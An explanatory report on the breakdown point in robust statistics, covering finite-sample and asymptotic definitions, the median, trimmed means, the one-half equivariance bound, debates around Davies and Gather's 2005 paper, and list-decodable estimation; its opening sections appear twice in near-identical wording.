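# The breakdown point: what share of outliers an estimator or a learning loss can tolerate

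## What it means for an estimator to break down

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that, replaced by arbitrary values, can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. It is one of the main measures in robust statistics, which studies how procedures behave when the data do not quite fit their assumptions. For example, if an estimator has a breakdown point of 1/10, bad observations must make up at least a tenth of the data before they can push the estimate as far off as one likes.

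An estimator is a rule that turns a data set into a guess at an unknown quantity. That quantity is often the location (centre) or scale (spread) of a distribution. The mean and the median both estimate location, and the standard deviation estimates scale. Many estimators minimise a loss, a penalty ρ(r) on the residual r, which is the gap between an observation and the value fitted to it. The mean minimises the sum of squared residuals, and the median minimises the sum of absolute residuals. Because choosing a loss amounts to choosing an estimator, people speak of the breakdown point of a loss, though strictly it belongs to the estimator that the loss produces.

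An outlier is an observation that does not come from the process under study, though it need not be a mistake. *Robust Statistical Methods* (Nagy, 2025), a set of course notes, uses measurements of temperature and light intensity for 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1. Forty-three of them lie on the main sequence, and the other four are giants. The giants are real stars, but they shift the mean and the covariance matrix (the usual summary of spread in two dimensions) so far that the resulting ellipse fits neither the centre nor the shape of the other 43. Breakdown analysis does not depend on where outliers come from, and it allows them to take any value.

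### One bad reading in ten

Take ten readings of the same quantity:

9.2, 9.5, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.6, 10.7

The ten readings sum to 100, so their mean is 10.0. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth readings, is also 10.0. Suppose someone enters the last reading as 1000 instead of 10.7. The mean jumps to 108.93, which is far from all ten readings. The median stays at 10.0 because the last reading was the largest of the ten before the error and still is.

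If we replace 10.7 with any value y instead of 1000, the mean is (89.3 + y)/10, or 8.93 + y/10, because the other nine readings add up to 89.3. For example, y = 9,999,910.7 gives a mean of one million. The nine good readings contribute a fixed 8.93, so the mean grows without limit as y increases.

A larger sample does not prevent a single outlier from breaking down the mean. Replacing one observation x with y in a sample of n moves the mean by (y − x)/n. With a million readings near 10, changing one to 1000 shifts the mean by only about 0.001, but a large enough y can still move it anywhere. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n, because one observation is enough at every sample size.

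### The definition for a finite sample

The definition that statisticians mostly use for a data set of fixed size goes back to a 1983 paper by David Donoho and Peter Huber, *The Notion of Breakdown Point*. Apart from the lettering, Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it like this:

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min { m ∈ {1, …, n} : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ }

The symbols read as follows.

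- x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the data set as it stands, with n observations.
- T is the estimator, so T(x) is the estimate from the original data. For the ten readings and the mean, T(x) = 10.0.
- m is the number of observations that may change.
- y is any data set of the same size n that differs from x in at most m places. The changed entries can be anything.
- "sup" is the supremum, the least upper bound of the gap |T(y) − T(x)| over all such y. It is infinite when the gap has no upper bound.
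- "min" picks out the smallest m for which this happens, and the factor 1/n turns that count into a share of the data.

The infinity in the formula means that the possible estimates have no bound, although each one is finite. A mean of 108.93 is a bad estimate, but it does not by itself amount to breakdown. The mean breaks down at m = 1 because changing one observation can move it by any amount.

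The breakdown point is defined for a given data set x, so in principle it can differ from one sample to the next. The mean's breakdown point is 1/n and the median's is about one half, whatever the data. For estimates of spread, however, repeated values in the data can lower the breakdown point.

The definition describes a worst case, as if an opponent could see the whole data set, knew which estimator would be used, and chose both the observations to overwrite and the values to write in. The notation of Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, separates these choices into a maximum over all the ways to select m of the n observations and then a supremum over the replacement values. With ten readings and m = 3, there are 120 possible selections. The opponent can also put all three false values at the same point on one side of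 the data, which independent typing errors would rarely do.

Statisticians disagree about how much this severity matters. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical notion "very pessimistic" and ask instead how many observations it takes to move an estimate by a set finite amount. Their definition becomes the classical one as that amount goes to infinity. Davies and Gather defend the infinite version because it keeps the definition simple. They compare it with a derivative, which is also a limit and still describes how a function responds to small finite changes. For location the comparison seems fair to me as far as it goes, since one bad reading in ten can ruin the mean but not the median.

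## What it means for an estimator to break down

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that, when replaced with arbitrary values, can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. It is one of the main measures in robust statistics, which studies how procedures behave when the data do not quite fit their assumptions. Bad values in a tenth of the data can push an estimator with a breakdown point of 1/10 arbitrarily far off, but it takes bad values in half the data to do this to an estimator with a breakdown point of 1/2.

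An estimator is a rule that turns a data set into a guess at an unknown quantity, often the location (centre) or scale (spread) of a distribution. The mean and the median both estimate location, and the standard deviation estimates scale. Many estimators minimise a loss, a penalty ρ(r) on the residual r, which is the gap between an observation and the value fitted to it. The mean minimises the sum of squared residuals, and the median minimises the sum of absolute residuals. Because choosing a loss amounts to choosing an estimator, people speak of the breakdown point of a loss, though strictly it belongs to the estimator that the loss produces.

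An outlier is an observation that does not come from the process under study. It need not be a mistake. The course notes *Robust Statistical Methods* (Nagy, 2025) use the example of the temperature and light intensity of 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1. Forty-three lie on the main sequence, and the other four are giants. The giants are real stars, but they distort the mean and the covariance matrix (the usual summary of spread in two dimensions) so much that the ellipse these define fits neither the centre nor the shape of the other 43. In breakdown analysis, outliers can come from any source and take any value.

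### One bad reading in ten

Take ten readings of the same quantity:

9.2, 9.5, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.6, 10.7

The ten readings sum to 100, so their mean is 10.0. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth readings, is also 10.0. Suppose someone enters the last reading as 1000 instead of 10.7. The mean jumps to 108.93, far from all nine good readings. The median stays at 10.0 because the wrong entry is still the largest of the ten, as the right one was.

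The value 1000 was an arbitrary choice. The other nine readings add up to 89.3, so if y replaces 10.7, the mean is (89.3 + y)/10, or 8.93 + y/10. A y of 9,999,910.7, for example, gives a mean of one million. The nine good readings contribute a fixed 8.93 and y has no upper limit, so the mean has no upper limit either.

A larger sample does not prevent a single outlier from breaking down the mean. Replacing one observation x by y in a sample of n moves the mean by (y − x)/n. With a million readings near 10, changing one to 1000 shifts the mean by only about 0.001, but a large enough y can still move the mean by any amount. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n.

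### The definition for a finite sample

The definition that statisticians mostly use for a data set of fixed size goes back to a 1983 paper by David Donoho and Peter Huber, *The Notion of Breakdown Point*. Apart from the lettering, Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it like this:

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min { m ∈ {1, …, n} : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ }

The symbols read as follows.

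- x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the data set as it stands, with n observations.
- T is the estimator, so T(x) is the estimate from the original data. For the ten readings and the mean, T(x) = 10.0.
- m is the number of observations that may change.
- y is any data set of the same size n that differs from x in at most m places. The changed entries can be anything.
- "sup" is the supremum, the least upper bound of the gap |T(y) − T(x)| over all such y. It is infinite when the gap has no upper bound.
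- "min" picks out the smallest m for which this happens, and the factor 1/n turns that count into a share of the data.

The infinity in the formula means that the possible estimates have no bound. The mean breaks down at m = 1 because changing one observation can move it arbitrarily far. Any single corrupted data set still gives a finite mean, such as 108.93, which is a bad estimate but does not by itself amount to breakdown.

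The breakdown point is defined for a particular data set x, so in principle it can differ from one sample to the next. It is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median, whatever the values in the data. For estimates of spread, however, repeated values can lower it.

The definition describes a severe worst case, as if an opponent who knew the whole data set and the estimator chose which observations to replace and what values to put in their place. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) separates these choices in its notation, taking a maximum over all the ways to select m of the n observations and then a supremum over the replacement values. With ten readings and m = 3, there are 120 possible selections. The opponent can also give all three readings the same false value, which independent typing errors would rarely do.

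Statisticians disagree about how much this severity matters. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical notion "very pessimistic" and ask instead how many observations it takes to move an estimate by a set finite amount. As that amount goes to infinity, their definition becomes the classical one. Davies and Gather defend the infinite version because it keeps the definition simple. They compare it with a derivative, which is also a limit and still describes how a function responds to small finite changes. For location the comparison seems fair, since one outlier in ten readings can badly distort the mean but not the median.

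### "Arbitrarily bad" for a centre and for a spread

The centre of a distribution can be any real number, so a bad estimate is one far from the true centre. An estimator of the centre breaks down when outliers can push its estimate towards plus or minus infinity.

Spread is positive, so an estimate of it can fail in two ways. It can grow without limit, which statisticians call explosion, or shrink to zero, which is collapse. An estimate of zero is a failure because it implies that the observations do not vary at all, and any later step that divides residuals by the estimate stops working.

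The difference |T(y) − T(x)| stays finite when an estimate of spread falls to zero, so it cannot be used to detect this kind of breakdown. The standard deviation of the ten readings is 0.47, so a fall to zero changes it by only 0.47. The usual remedy is to compare two spreads s₁ and s₂ by |log(s₁/s₂)|, and Davies and Gather use a matrix version for data in several dimensions. On this scale, estimates ten times too large and ten times too small are both 2.3 away from the truth, and zero is infinitely far away. Serfling gets the same effect by tracking s + 1/s, which goes to infinity as s approaches either zero or infinity.

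A more general definition covers both centre and spread. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*, an estimator breaks down when no compact set inside the parameter space contains all the estimates that m changes can produce. The parameter space is the set of values that the unknown quantity can take, and a compact set on the real line is one that is bounded and includes its own end points. Estimates of a centre stay in such a set if they all lie between −M and M for some finite M, and estimates of a spread do if they all lie between 1/M and M. If the parameter space for a spread includes zero, only explosion counts as breakdown. The rest of this report follows the common convention that collapse counts too.

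### Replacing or adding, fatal or tolerated

In the definition above, bad values replace good ones and n stays fixed. Another definition keeps all the good observations and adds bad ones. Donoho and Huber's paper is the usual reference for both. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses the second definition. It starts with h good observations, adds n − h arbitrary ones, and defines the bad share as (n − h)/n, where n is the size of the enlarged sample. If n is instead the original sample size and m points are added, the share is m/(n + m).

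Adding the value 1000 to the ten readings gives eleven numbers with a sum of 1100 and a mean of 100. The median moves from 10.0 to 10.1. One added point can move the mean arbitrarily far, so under this version its breakdown point is 1/11 instead of 1/10.

Replacing m of n observations is the same as deleting m of them and then adding m bad ones to the n − m that remain. Serfling turns this fact into a lemma that connects the two versions of the breakdown point. The versions differ in how many good observations are left. Suppose that an estimator breaks down when a quarter of a large sample is bad. With 100 observations, the opponent can replace 25 and leave 75, a ratio of one bad to three good. An opponent who can only add observations faces all 100 good ones and needs about 33 bad ones to reach the same ratio. In general, if r is the breakdown point in large samples, the opponent has to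 replace about r·n observations or add about n·r/(1 − r). In both cases, bad observations make up a share r of the final sample.

In small samples the adding and replacement fractions can differ slightly, as 1/11 and 1/10 do. Serfling proves inequalities that keep them close and shows that if either has a limit as n grows, the other has the same limit. He therefore excuses comparisons of one estimator's adding fraction with another's replacement fraction. Some authors prefer the adding version because nobody has to decide which points to remove, and it often gives a simpler expression. The argument for replacement is that it stays with the data set at hand.

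A second difference in convention causes more confusion because it changes the breakdown point reported for the same estimator and the same kind of contamination. Some texts report the largest share of outliers that the estimator can tolerate, and others report the smallest share that makes it break down. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) and *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) both report the largest tolerable share. The mean of ten readings can tolerate no bad values and breaks down with one, so its breakdown point is 0 in some texts and 1/10 in others. For the median of ten readings, the two figures are 4/10 and 5/10. The two conventions always differ by 1/n, which is negligible in a sample of thousands but noticeable in a sample of ten.

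From here on, "breakdown point" means the smallest fatal share under replacement, unless the text names another version.

### The definition for large samples

The exact count for a given n often matters less than what happens as n grows. The asymptotic definition therefore applies the estimator to a whole distribution instead of a sample. The mean of a distribution is its expected value, and its median is the point that splits the probability in half. A sample can be treated the same way, as a distribution that puts probability 1/n on each observation.

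Contamination then becomes a mixture. Let P₀ be the distribution of the good data and Q any other distribution at all. The contaminated distribution is

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

One can picture drawing from it in two steps. First toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability ε. On tails take an observation from P₀, and on heads take one from Q. All the mixtures that can arise for a given ε, over every possible Q, form what statisticians call the contamination neighbourhood of P₀. Nagy defines the maximum bias b(ε) as the largest gap |T(P) − T(P₀)| over that neighbourhood. When the estimate has an unlimited range, the asymptotic breakdown point is the value of ε at which b(ε) becomes infinite:

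ε* = inf { ε > 0 : b(ε) = ∞ }

Here "inf", the infimum, is the greatest lower bound of the fatal values of ε. Since ε can take any value between 0 and 1, the 1/n discrepancy between the largest tolerable share and the smallest fatal share disappears.

The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε) times the mean of P₀ plus ε times the mean of Q. If P₀ has mean 10, ε is one in a thousand, and Q has a mean of one billion, the mixture has a mean of 1,000,009.99. For any ε above zero, a distant enough Q can shift the mean by any amount, so b(ε) is infinite and the breakdown point of the mean is 0. The finite-sample breakdown point, 1/n, also goes to 0 as n grows. The median's asymptotic breakdown point is 1/2.

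Mixtures are one way to define which distributions are close to P₀. The definition in Davies and Gather allows others by taking all distributions within a distance ε of P₀ under a chosen measure of distance. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Davies and Gather later pointed out in *The Breakdown Point* (2007) that two samples of size n that differ in exactly k observations are k/n apart on this measure, which connects the large-sample definition to the counting definition. They also showed that the same estimate of spread can have different breakdown points under two reasonable distances, so the choice of distance can matter.

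### Where the notion comes from

The idea is slightly older than its name. In 1967, J. L. Hodges published a paper on the "tolerance of extreme values" of estimates of location. Frank Hampel introduced the term "break-down point" on page 27 of his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, and published a version in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971).

In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) credits Hodges as the inspiration for Hampel's own concept, but describes Hodges's concept as much more limited and formally not a special case of it. He also points out that the term does not appear in the 1967 paper, contrary to a claim that it does.

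Hampel's thesis developed what statisticians now call influence functions, which use a straight line to approximate the effect of a tiny share of contamination. The approximation is good only up to some distance from the assumed model, and he wanted the breakdown point to help determine how far. At that point, the true error becomes infinite and the straight line is useless. His rule of thumb is that, under mild conditions, the approximation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

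Hampel's original definition was asymptotic and measured closeness between distributions by the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are close by this measure if one can turn into the other by moving a small share of the probability anywhere and the rest only a little. The distance therefore covers gross errors in a few observations as well as slight errors, such as rounding, in all of them. Hampel worded his definition in terms of compact sets because he had correlations in mind as well as centres, and a correlation lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot go to infinity.

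Informal finite-sample versions of the breakdown point were in use by 1972. Donoho proposed a simplified one in 1982, and he and Huber gave it its standard form in 1983. Hampel never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition, since "different needs require different definitions". Most later work adopted the 1983 version, and Ke and Avella Medina still start from it.

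## Estimating a centre: from the mean to the median, and the limit of one half

One bad reading in ten can shift the mean by any amount, while the median of the same readings hardly moves. Bad readings can shift the median by any amount too, but only once they make up at least half of the total.

### The median

The median of ten readings is halfway between the fifth and the sixth in order. Suppose an opponent may replace four readings. To raise the median as much as possible, the opponent replaces the four smallest (9.2, 9.5, 9.7 and 9.8) with huge values. The six remaining genuine readings then fill the first six places: 9.9, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.6, 10.7. The median is 10.65, whether the false values are 1000 or a billion. Replacing the four largest readings with very low values instead lowers the median to 9.35. So four bad readings out of ten can move the median by at most 0.65.

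After a fifth replacement, only five genuine readings are left, and a false value y is sixth in order. The median becomes (10.7 + y)/2, which is 505.35 for y = 1000 and grows without limit as y increases. The breakdown point is therefore 5/10.

For any sample size, the median lies between the smallest and the largest genuine reading as long as genuine readings are in the majority. The opponent needs n/2 replacements if n is even and (n + 1)/2 if n is odd. One formula covers both cases:

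ε* = ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ / n

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With three readings the formula gives 2/3 and with eleven it gives 6/11, so the median's breakdown point is somewhat above one half in small odd samples. The excess is 1/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows.

### Trimmed means and pairwise averages

Many estimators lie between the mean and the median, and *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* proves a result that helps to place them. The j-th smallest of n readings breaks down when the opponent replaces j readings (sending them towards minus infinity) or n − j + 1 readings (sending them towards plus infinity), whichever number is smaller. The minimum and the maximum therefore break down after one replacement, and the middle of the sample tolerates the most replacements.

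A trimmed mean drops the g smallest and the g largest readings and averages the rest. With g = 2, this drops 9.2, 9.5, 10.6 and 10.7 from the ten readings, and the other six average 10.0. If the opponent turns the two smallest readings into 1000, the trimming removes both false values, and the estimate rises only to 10.3. If the opponent does this to the three smallest, one false value remains after trimming, and the estimate jumps to 175.3. The breakdown point is (g + 1)/n, here 3/10. In large samples it equals the share trimmed from each end. The estimator cannot tolerate the total share trimmed, which is twice as large, because the opponent can put all the false values on the same side.

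The Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed in 1963, is the median of the averages of all pairs of readings, including each reading paired with itself. The ten readings give 55 averages, with a median of 10.0.

An average is safe only if both of its readings are genuine. If a share ε of a large sample is bad, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs are safe. The median of the averages holds as long as safe averages are in the majority, so the estimate breaks down when

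(1 − ε)² = 1/2, which gives ε = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29.

With three bad readings out of ten, 28 of the 55 pairwise averages are safe, meaning they use only genuine readings, and 28 is a bare majority. With four bad readings only 21 are safe, so the breakdown point is 4/10. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* shows that leaving out the self-pairs, in which a reading is averaged with itself, lowers the figure for ten readings to 3/10 but does not change the large-sample limit.

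| Estimator | Ten readings | Fifty readings | Limit for large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/10 | 1/50 | 0 |
| Mean after trimming 20% from each end | 3/10 | 11/50 | 0.20 |
| Hodges–Lehmann, with self-pairs | 4/10 | 15/50 | 0.29 |
| Median | 5/10 | 25/50 | 0.50 |

People still use the estimators in the middle of the table because the median makes less efficient use of clean data.

### Why no estimator of this kind exceeds one half

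All four estimators are translation equivariant, meaning that adding a constant c to every observation adds c to the estimate, or T(x + c) = T(x) + c. This is a natural requirement for an estimate of a centre. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Kelvin adds 273.15 to each reading, so it should also add 273.15 to the centre.

This property alone rules out a breakdown point above the median's. Add 1000 to the five largest of the ten readings:

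9.2, 9.5, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 1010.1, 1010.2, 1010.3, 1010.6, 1010.7

An opponent may have moved five readings up from a true centre near 10, or five down from a true centre near 1010. The data fit both cases equally well, and no single estimate can be close to both centres.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a translation-equivariant estimator T does not break down when the opponent replaces m = ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ observations of a sample x.

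1. There is then a finite number M such that |T(y) − T(x)| ≤ M for every data set y that differs from x in at most m places.
2. Build a data set z by adding c to m of the observations and leaving the other n − m alone. It differs from x in m places, so T(z) is within M of T(x).
3. Subtract c from every entry of z. The m shifted observations return to their original values, and the other n − m are now wrong. Since n − m is at most m, the estimate from this data set, T(z − c), is also within M of T(x).
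4. By equivariance, T(z − c) = T(z) − c. The two estimates are thus exactly c apart, but both lie within M of T(x), so c cannot exceed 2M.
5. The opponent can choose any c, including one larger than 2M, which is a contradiction.

So the breakdown point of T is at most ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n. The median reaches it, so the limit is exact. The same limit applies to data with several columns, a result that *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) credits to a 1991 paper by Hendrik Lopuhaä and Peter Rousseeuw. The limit also applies if the opponent corrupts single cells of the table instead of whole rows, because they can concentrate the bad cells in a few rows.

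### The general bound

Davies and Gather extended the argument from shifts to other transformations of the data. Their result covers estimators that change in a matching way whenever a transformation from some family is applied to the data. If a transformation in that family, repeated often enough, carries every possible value of the unknown quantity arbitrarily far from its starting point, the estimator breaks down, at the latest, when the opponent controls half of the observations that the transformation moves.

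In symbols, for a distribution P and for a sample x of size n:

ε*(T, P) ≤ (1 − Δ(P))/2

ε*(T, x) ≤ ⌊(n − nΔ + 1)/2⌋ / n

- G is the family of transformations g of the data. It has to be a group, so each transformation has an inverse and any two of them combine into a third.
- h_g is the matching change in the unknown quantity θ. The estimator is equivariant if T(g(x)) = h_g(T(x)) for every g in G.
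- G₁ contains the transformations that carry θ away without limit. A transformation g belongs to G₁ if, after k repetitions, the smallest distance over all θ between θ and its new position goes to infinity with k.
- Δ(P) is the largest share of the data that some transformation in G₁ leaves in place. In the formula for samples, Δ is that share among the n observations.

The proof is the same as above, with k applications of g in place of the shift by c. A shift moves every point, so Δ is 0 for estimates of a centre, and the bound is one half.

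For estimates of spread, the transformations include stretching the data about a point, which leaves that point fixed. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven readings, five of them equal to 1.3. Stretching about 1.3 does not change those five, so Δ is 5/11 and no equivariant estimate of spread can have a breakdown point above 3/11 for this sample. Without repeated values, the bound would be 5/11.

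The theorem gives no limit if G₁ is empty, as it is when estimating the probability p that a coin lands heads. The natural transformation swaps heads and tails, which turns p into 1 − p, and a second swap restores p, so repeating the swap never sends the parameter off to infinity. Davies and Gather cite a 2001 result by Andreas Ruckstuhl and Alan Welsh that a breakdown point of 1 is attainable for this problem.

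The limit can also fall below one half if the estimate must follow every stretching, rotation and shear of the data as well as every shift. When a third of the data lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle in the plane, symmetry forces the estimate to the middle. These transformations turn any triangle into any other, so the estimate for any triangle must be the average of its three corners. Moving one corner far away moves that average without limit, so a third of the data is enough to break the estimator. In k dimensions, the corresponding share is 1/(k + 1).

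For some other samples, one half is attainable. Rousseeuw, in a comment published with the 2005 paper, studied samples in which no more than k points lie on any one flat surface (a line in the plane, an ordinary plane in space). He proved that the breakdown point of an estimator of this stricter kind cannot exceed ⌊(n − k + 1)/2⌋/n if the estimate always stays clear of the edge of the data cloud. For ten points in the plane, no three of them on a line, this lowers the limit from 5/10 to 4/10.

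### Estimators that never break down

An estimator that does not have to be equivariant can easily have a breakdown point above one half. One that returns 75 for every data set has a breakdown point of 1, because no data can move it. The smallest absolute value in the sample also has a breakdown point above one half. For the ten readings it is 9.2, and it stays between 0 and 10.7 as long as one genuine reading is left, so the opponent has to replace all ten to make it arbitrarily large.

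Those two estimators are useless as estimates of a centre, but a referee's question led Davies and Gather to a more respectable example. The task is to estimate the slope of a line through the origin when two thirds of the observations have input 0 and one third have input 1. The referee asked for an estimator that is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true slope as the sample grows, and that has a breakdown point above 1/3. Their answer was to take the least squares estimate, which minimises the sum of squared residuals, and clip it to the range from −n to n:

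T = max{−n, min{n, T_LS}}

The result always stays within that range, so for any given n it is bounded and its breakdown point is 1. It is also consistent, because the range widens as n grows and the true slope eventually lies well inside it.

Clipping also gives the mean a formal breakdown point of 1, but it offers little protection. Suppose we clip the mean of a million readings near 10 to the range from minus one million to one million. A single false reading, if it is large enough, still moves the clipped mean to one million. Requiring equivariance rules out clipping, because a clipped mean does not shift by ten million when someone adds ten million to every reading.

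Clipping is more useful when the limits come from real knowledge. If the true centre must lie between 0 and 20, clipping any estimate to that range gives a breakdown point of 1. The proof of the one-half limit does not apply, because it requires shifts c of any size, and the known range rules out large ones. No amount of bad data can cause an error above 20, though an error of 20 may still be serious. Davies and Gather accept that an estimator without equivariance may be preferable in such cases.

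Several discussants of the 2005 paper objected to the clipped estimator. Xuming He granted that such clipping is mathematically legitimate but thought it goes against the spirit of the breakdown point, and wrote that a claimed breakdown point of 1 tends to make him suspect a misuse. Marc Genton and André Lucas proposed changing the definition so that an estimator breaks down when its value no longer carries information about the genuine data. One extreme outlier fixes the clipped estimate at n or −n whatever the other observations are, so under this definition the estimator breaks down after a single replacement. Hannu Oja and David Tyler suggested that an estimator should count as broken down when its estimate reaches the boundary of its possible values, which would also count constant estimators as broken down.

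Davies and Gather replied to Genton and Lucas that a tiny change to the estimator defeats the new definition. If 1/n times the average of the sines of the observations is added to the clipped estimate, the total still varies with the genuine data when the main part is stuck at n. The breakdown point is then 1 again, and the estimator is still consistent. They also argued that the new definition measures the wrong thing. German insurers, for example, have to use life expectancies fixed by law. If the law said 75 for every man, the insurers would be affected but survive, whereas a figure of 65 would ruin them. Neither figure depends on the data, but 65 is much further from the truth.

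After this exchange, equivariance seems to be the best available safeguard for estimates of a centre. Davies and Gather claimed only that they knew of no problem in which anyone had shown, without using equivariance, that reasonable estimators must have a breakdown point below 1.

Hampel did not think the breakdown point needed equivariance, and cited correlations as a case without any. Davies and Gather answered with an experiment on 20 points whose rank correlation, a measure of how closely two orderings agree, was −0.332. They moved the points one at a time towards a rising curve. The correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen, and each value was reasonable for the data at that stage. They contrasted this with the median of 20 values near zero that are moved one by one about 200 units to the right. The median stays near zero for nine moves and jumps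 to about 100 on the tenth. They thought only this jump deserved to be called a breakdown.

### A signal in 99% noise

Davies and Gather also doubted that equivariance fully explains the figure of one half. They compared two samples, in which λ is a large number:

1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 + λ, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ

1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 + λ, 1.51 + λ, 1.8 + λ

In the upper sample, the far group is an exact copy of the near group, as in the proof above, so every translation-equivariant estimator breaks down. In the lower sample, one value is off by 0.01. The median also breaks down there, since it is 1.55 + λ/2. But an estimator that searches the data for the pattern 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, shifted by any amount, and reports the location of the best match is also translation-equivariant, and it stays with the near group however large λ is.

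The pattern-finder is artificial, but similar situations occur in practice. The genuine data may be a small set of points lying very close to a straight line, surrounded by random noise. An equivariant method may be able to find the line even if 99% of the points are noise. In their reply to the discussants, Davies and Gather illustrated this with the smile of the Cheshire cat, drawn in dots that gradually disappear into noise, and pointed to real cases in computer vision.

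None of this contradicts the theorem, because its worst case includes an opponent who places a copy of the signal somewhere else, which random noise does not do. Davies and Gather therefore suggested a modified breakdown point that considers only a chosen class of contaminated data sets. If the class contains no copies of the signal, equivariant estimators can have a modified breakdown point above one half.

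Rousseeuw was less convinced by the two samples. Breakdown is a worst-case notion, so in his view one bad configuration is enough to establish the limit. He added that other properties of the median explain its behaviour in the lower sample. One is that if no observation moves by more than δ, the median moves by no more than δ, so changing 1.5 + λ to 1.51 + λ shifts it by at most 0.01. Davies and Gather agreed that one can often calculate an estimator's breakdown point directly in this way.

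Hampel objected to the pattern-finder itself, guessing that its breakdown point is only 0.005 if small shifts in all the observations count as contamination, as they do under the Prokhorov distance in his original definition. An estimator that depends on an exact pattern easily fails when the pattern is slightly blurred. Davies and Gather accepted that the pattern-finder's breakdown point must be low, and said they had meant only to draw attention to the phenomenon.

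Tyler supported their point with estimators used in practice. Some losses level off for large residuals, so far outliers have almost no influence and the estimate settles where the data are most tightly packed. Bad observations that are more spread out than the good ones cannot break such an estimator, even when they are in the majority, but a compact bad cluster can. In Tyler's simulated example, 80% of the data had a standard deviation of 1 and 20% formed a tight cluster five units away. When the loss was narrow enough, the estimate went to the tight cluster. Tyler added that in some applications this cluster would be the data of interest, so the estimate was not obviously wrong. Davies and Gather wrote that they had not known such estimators behave this way and would otherwise have used them as their example.

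I think the limit of one half matters mainly when an opponent chooses the false data, and much less when errors are scattered. An analyst who fears coordinated false data should treat the limit as firm.

### A short list of answers

When most of the data are bad and may imitate the good data, no single estimate is guaranteed to be close to the truth. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) gives the same reason as the proof above, that the outliers can all come from a copy of the genuine distribution with a distant centre. List-decodable estimation can still produce a short list of estimates and guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. The name comes from error-correcting codes, where a decoder may return several possible messages when there are too many errors.

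In one dimension the method is simple. Suppose that at least three of ten readings are genuine, and that the genuine ones lie within 0.5 of their centre. The data are

9.9, 10.1, 10.2, 49.8, 50.0, 50.1, 199.9, 200.0, 200.3, 1000

Any window of width 1 that holds at least three readings could contain the genuine ones. There are such windows near 10, 50 and 200, so the list has three entries and excludes the reading of 1000. Ten readings can fill at most three separate windows with three readings each. In general, if a share α of the data is genuine, the list needs about 1/α entries. In the worst case, it cannot be much shorter. If the data consist of k equal clusters, each could be the genuine one, as *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out, so the list has to cover them all.

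The computation is much harder in many dimensions. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2020) credits a 2017 paper with the first algorithm that finds a list of order 1/α in a reasonable time, and gives a much faster one. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes how to generalise filtering, a method for ordinary robust estimation, to produce such lists.

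*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches an argument for why the list can be short in any number of dimensions. It assumes that the genuine data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A centre is consistent if a share α of the observed data could have come from such a distribution around it. Suppose there were 4/α consistent centres, all far apart, and every point in space were assigned to the nearest one. Because of the distance between centres, at least half of each normal distribution would fall in its own centre's region, so each region would hold at least α/2 of the observed data. Together the regions would hold at least twice as much data as there is, so there must be fewer than 4/α such centres.

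"Far apart" here means a distance of order √(log(1/α)), and the best entry on a list of this length can be wrong by about that much. Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can reduce this error. To guarantee an error of at most ε, where ε is now a distance rather than a share of outliers, the list needs about exp(C·log²(1/α)/ε²) entries for a constant C. This length does not depend on the number of dimensions, but halving ε raises it to the fourth power.

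The corrupted data alone may not be enough to choose an estimate from the list. A small set of trusted observations can solve this. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, divided by ε², so a few clean points can be enough even when there are very many dimensions. Another solution is to assume less powerful contamination. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) does this, building a list that allows for a majority of corrupted samples and then running a tournament between its entries to find one almost as accurate as the best.

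## Estimating spread: two ways to fail

Far outliers can make an estimate of spread arbitrarily large, and observations that sit too close together can shrink it to zero. The breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that must be replaced to cause either failure.

Analysts often look for outliers by dividing each observation's distance from the centre by the estimate of spread. An estimate that has exploded makes real outliers look ordinary, which statisticians call masking, while one that has collapsed makes ordinary observations look like outliers, which they call swamping.

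The log scale introduced earlier captures both explosion and collapse to zero. An ordinary difference would miss the collapse, as Ruckdeschel and Horbenko (2010) point out in *Yet another breakdown point notion*, which studies data that cannot be negative, such as a bank's losses. If only explosion counted, the gap between the first and second percentiles would have a breakdown point near 1, because almost all the losses would have to be huge before the gap became huge. Yet the gap is zero as soon as 2% of the losses are zero.

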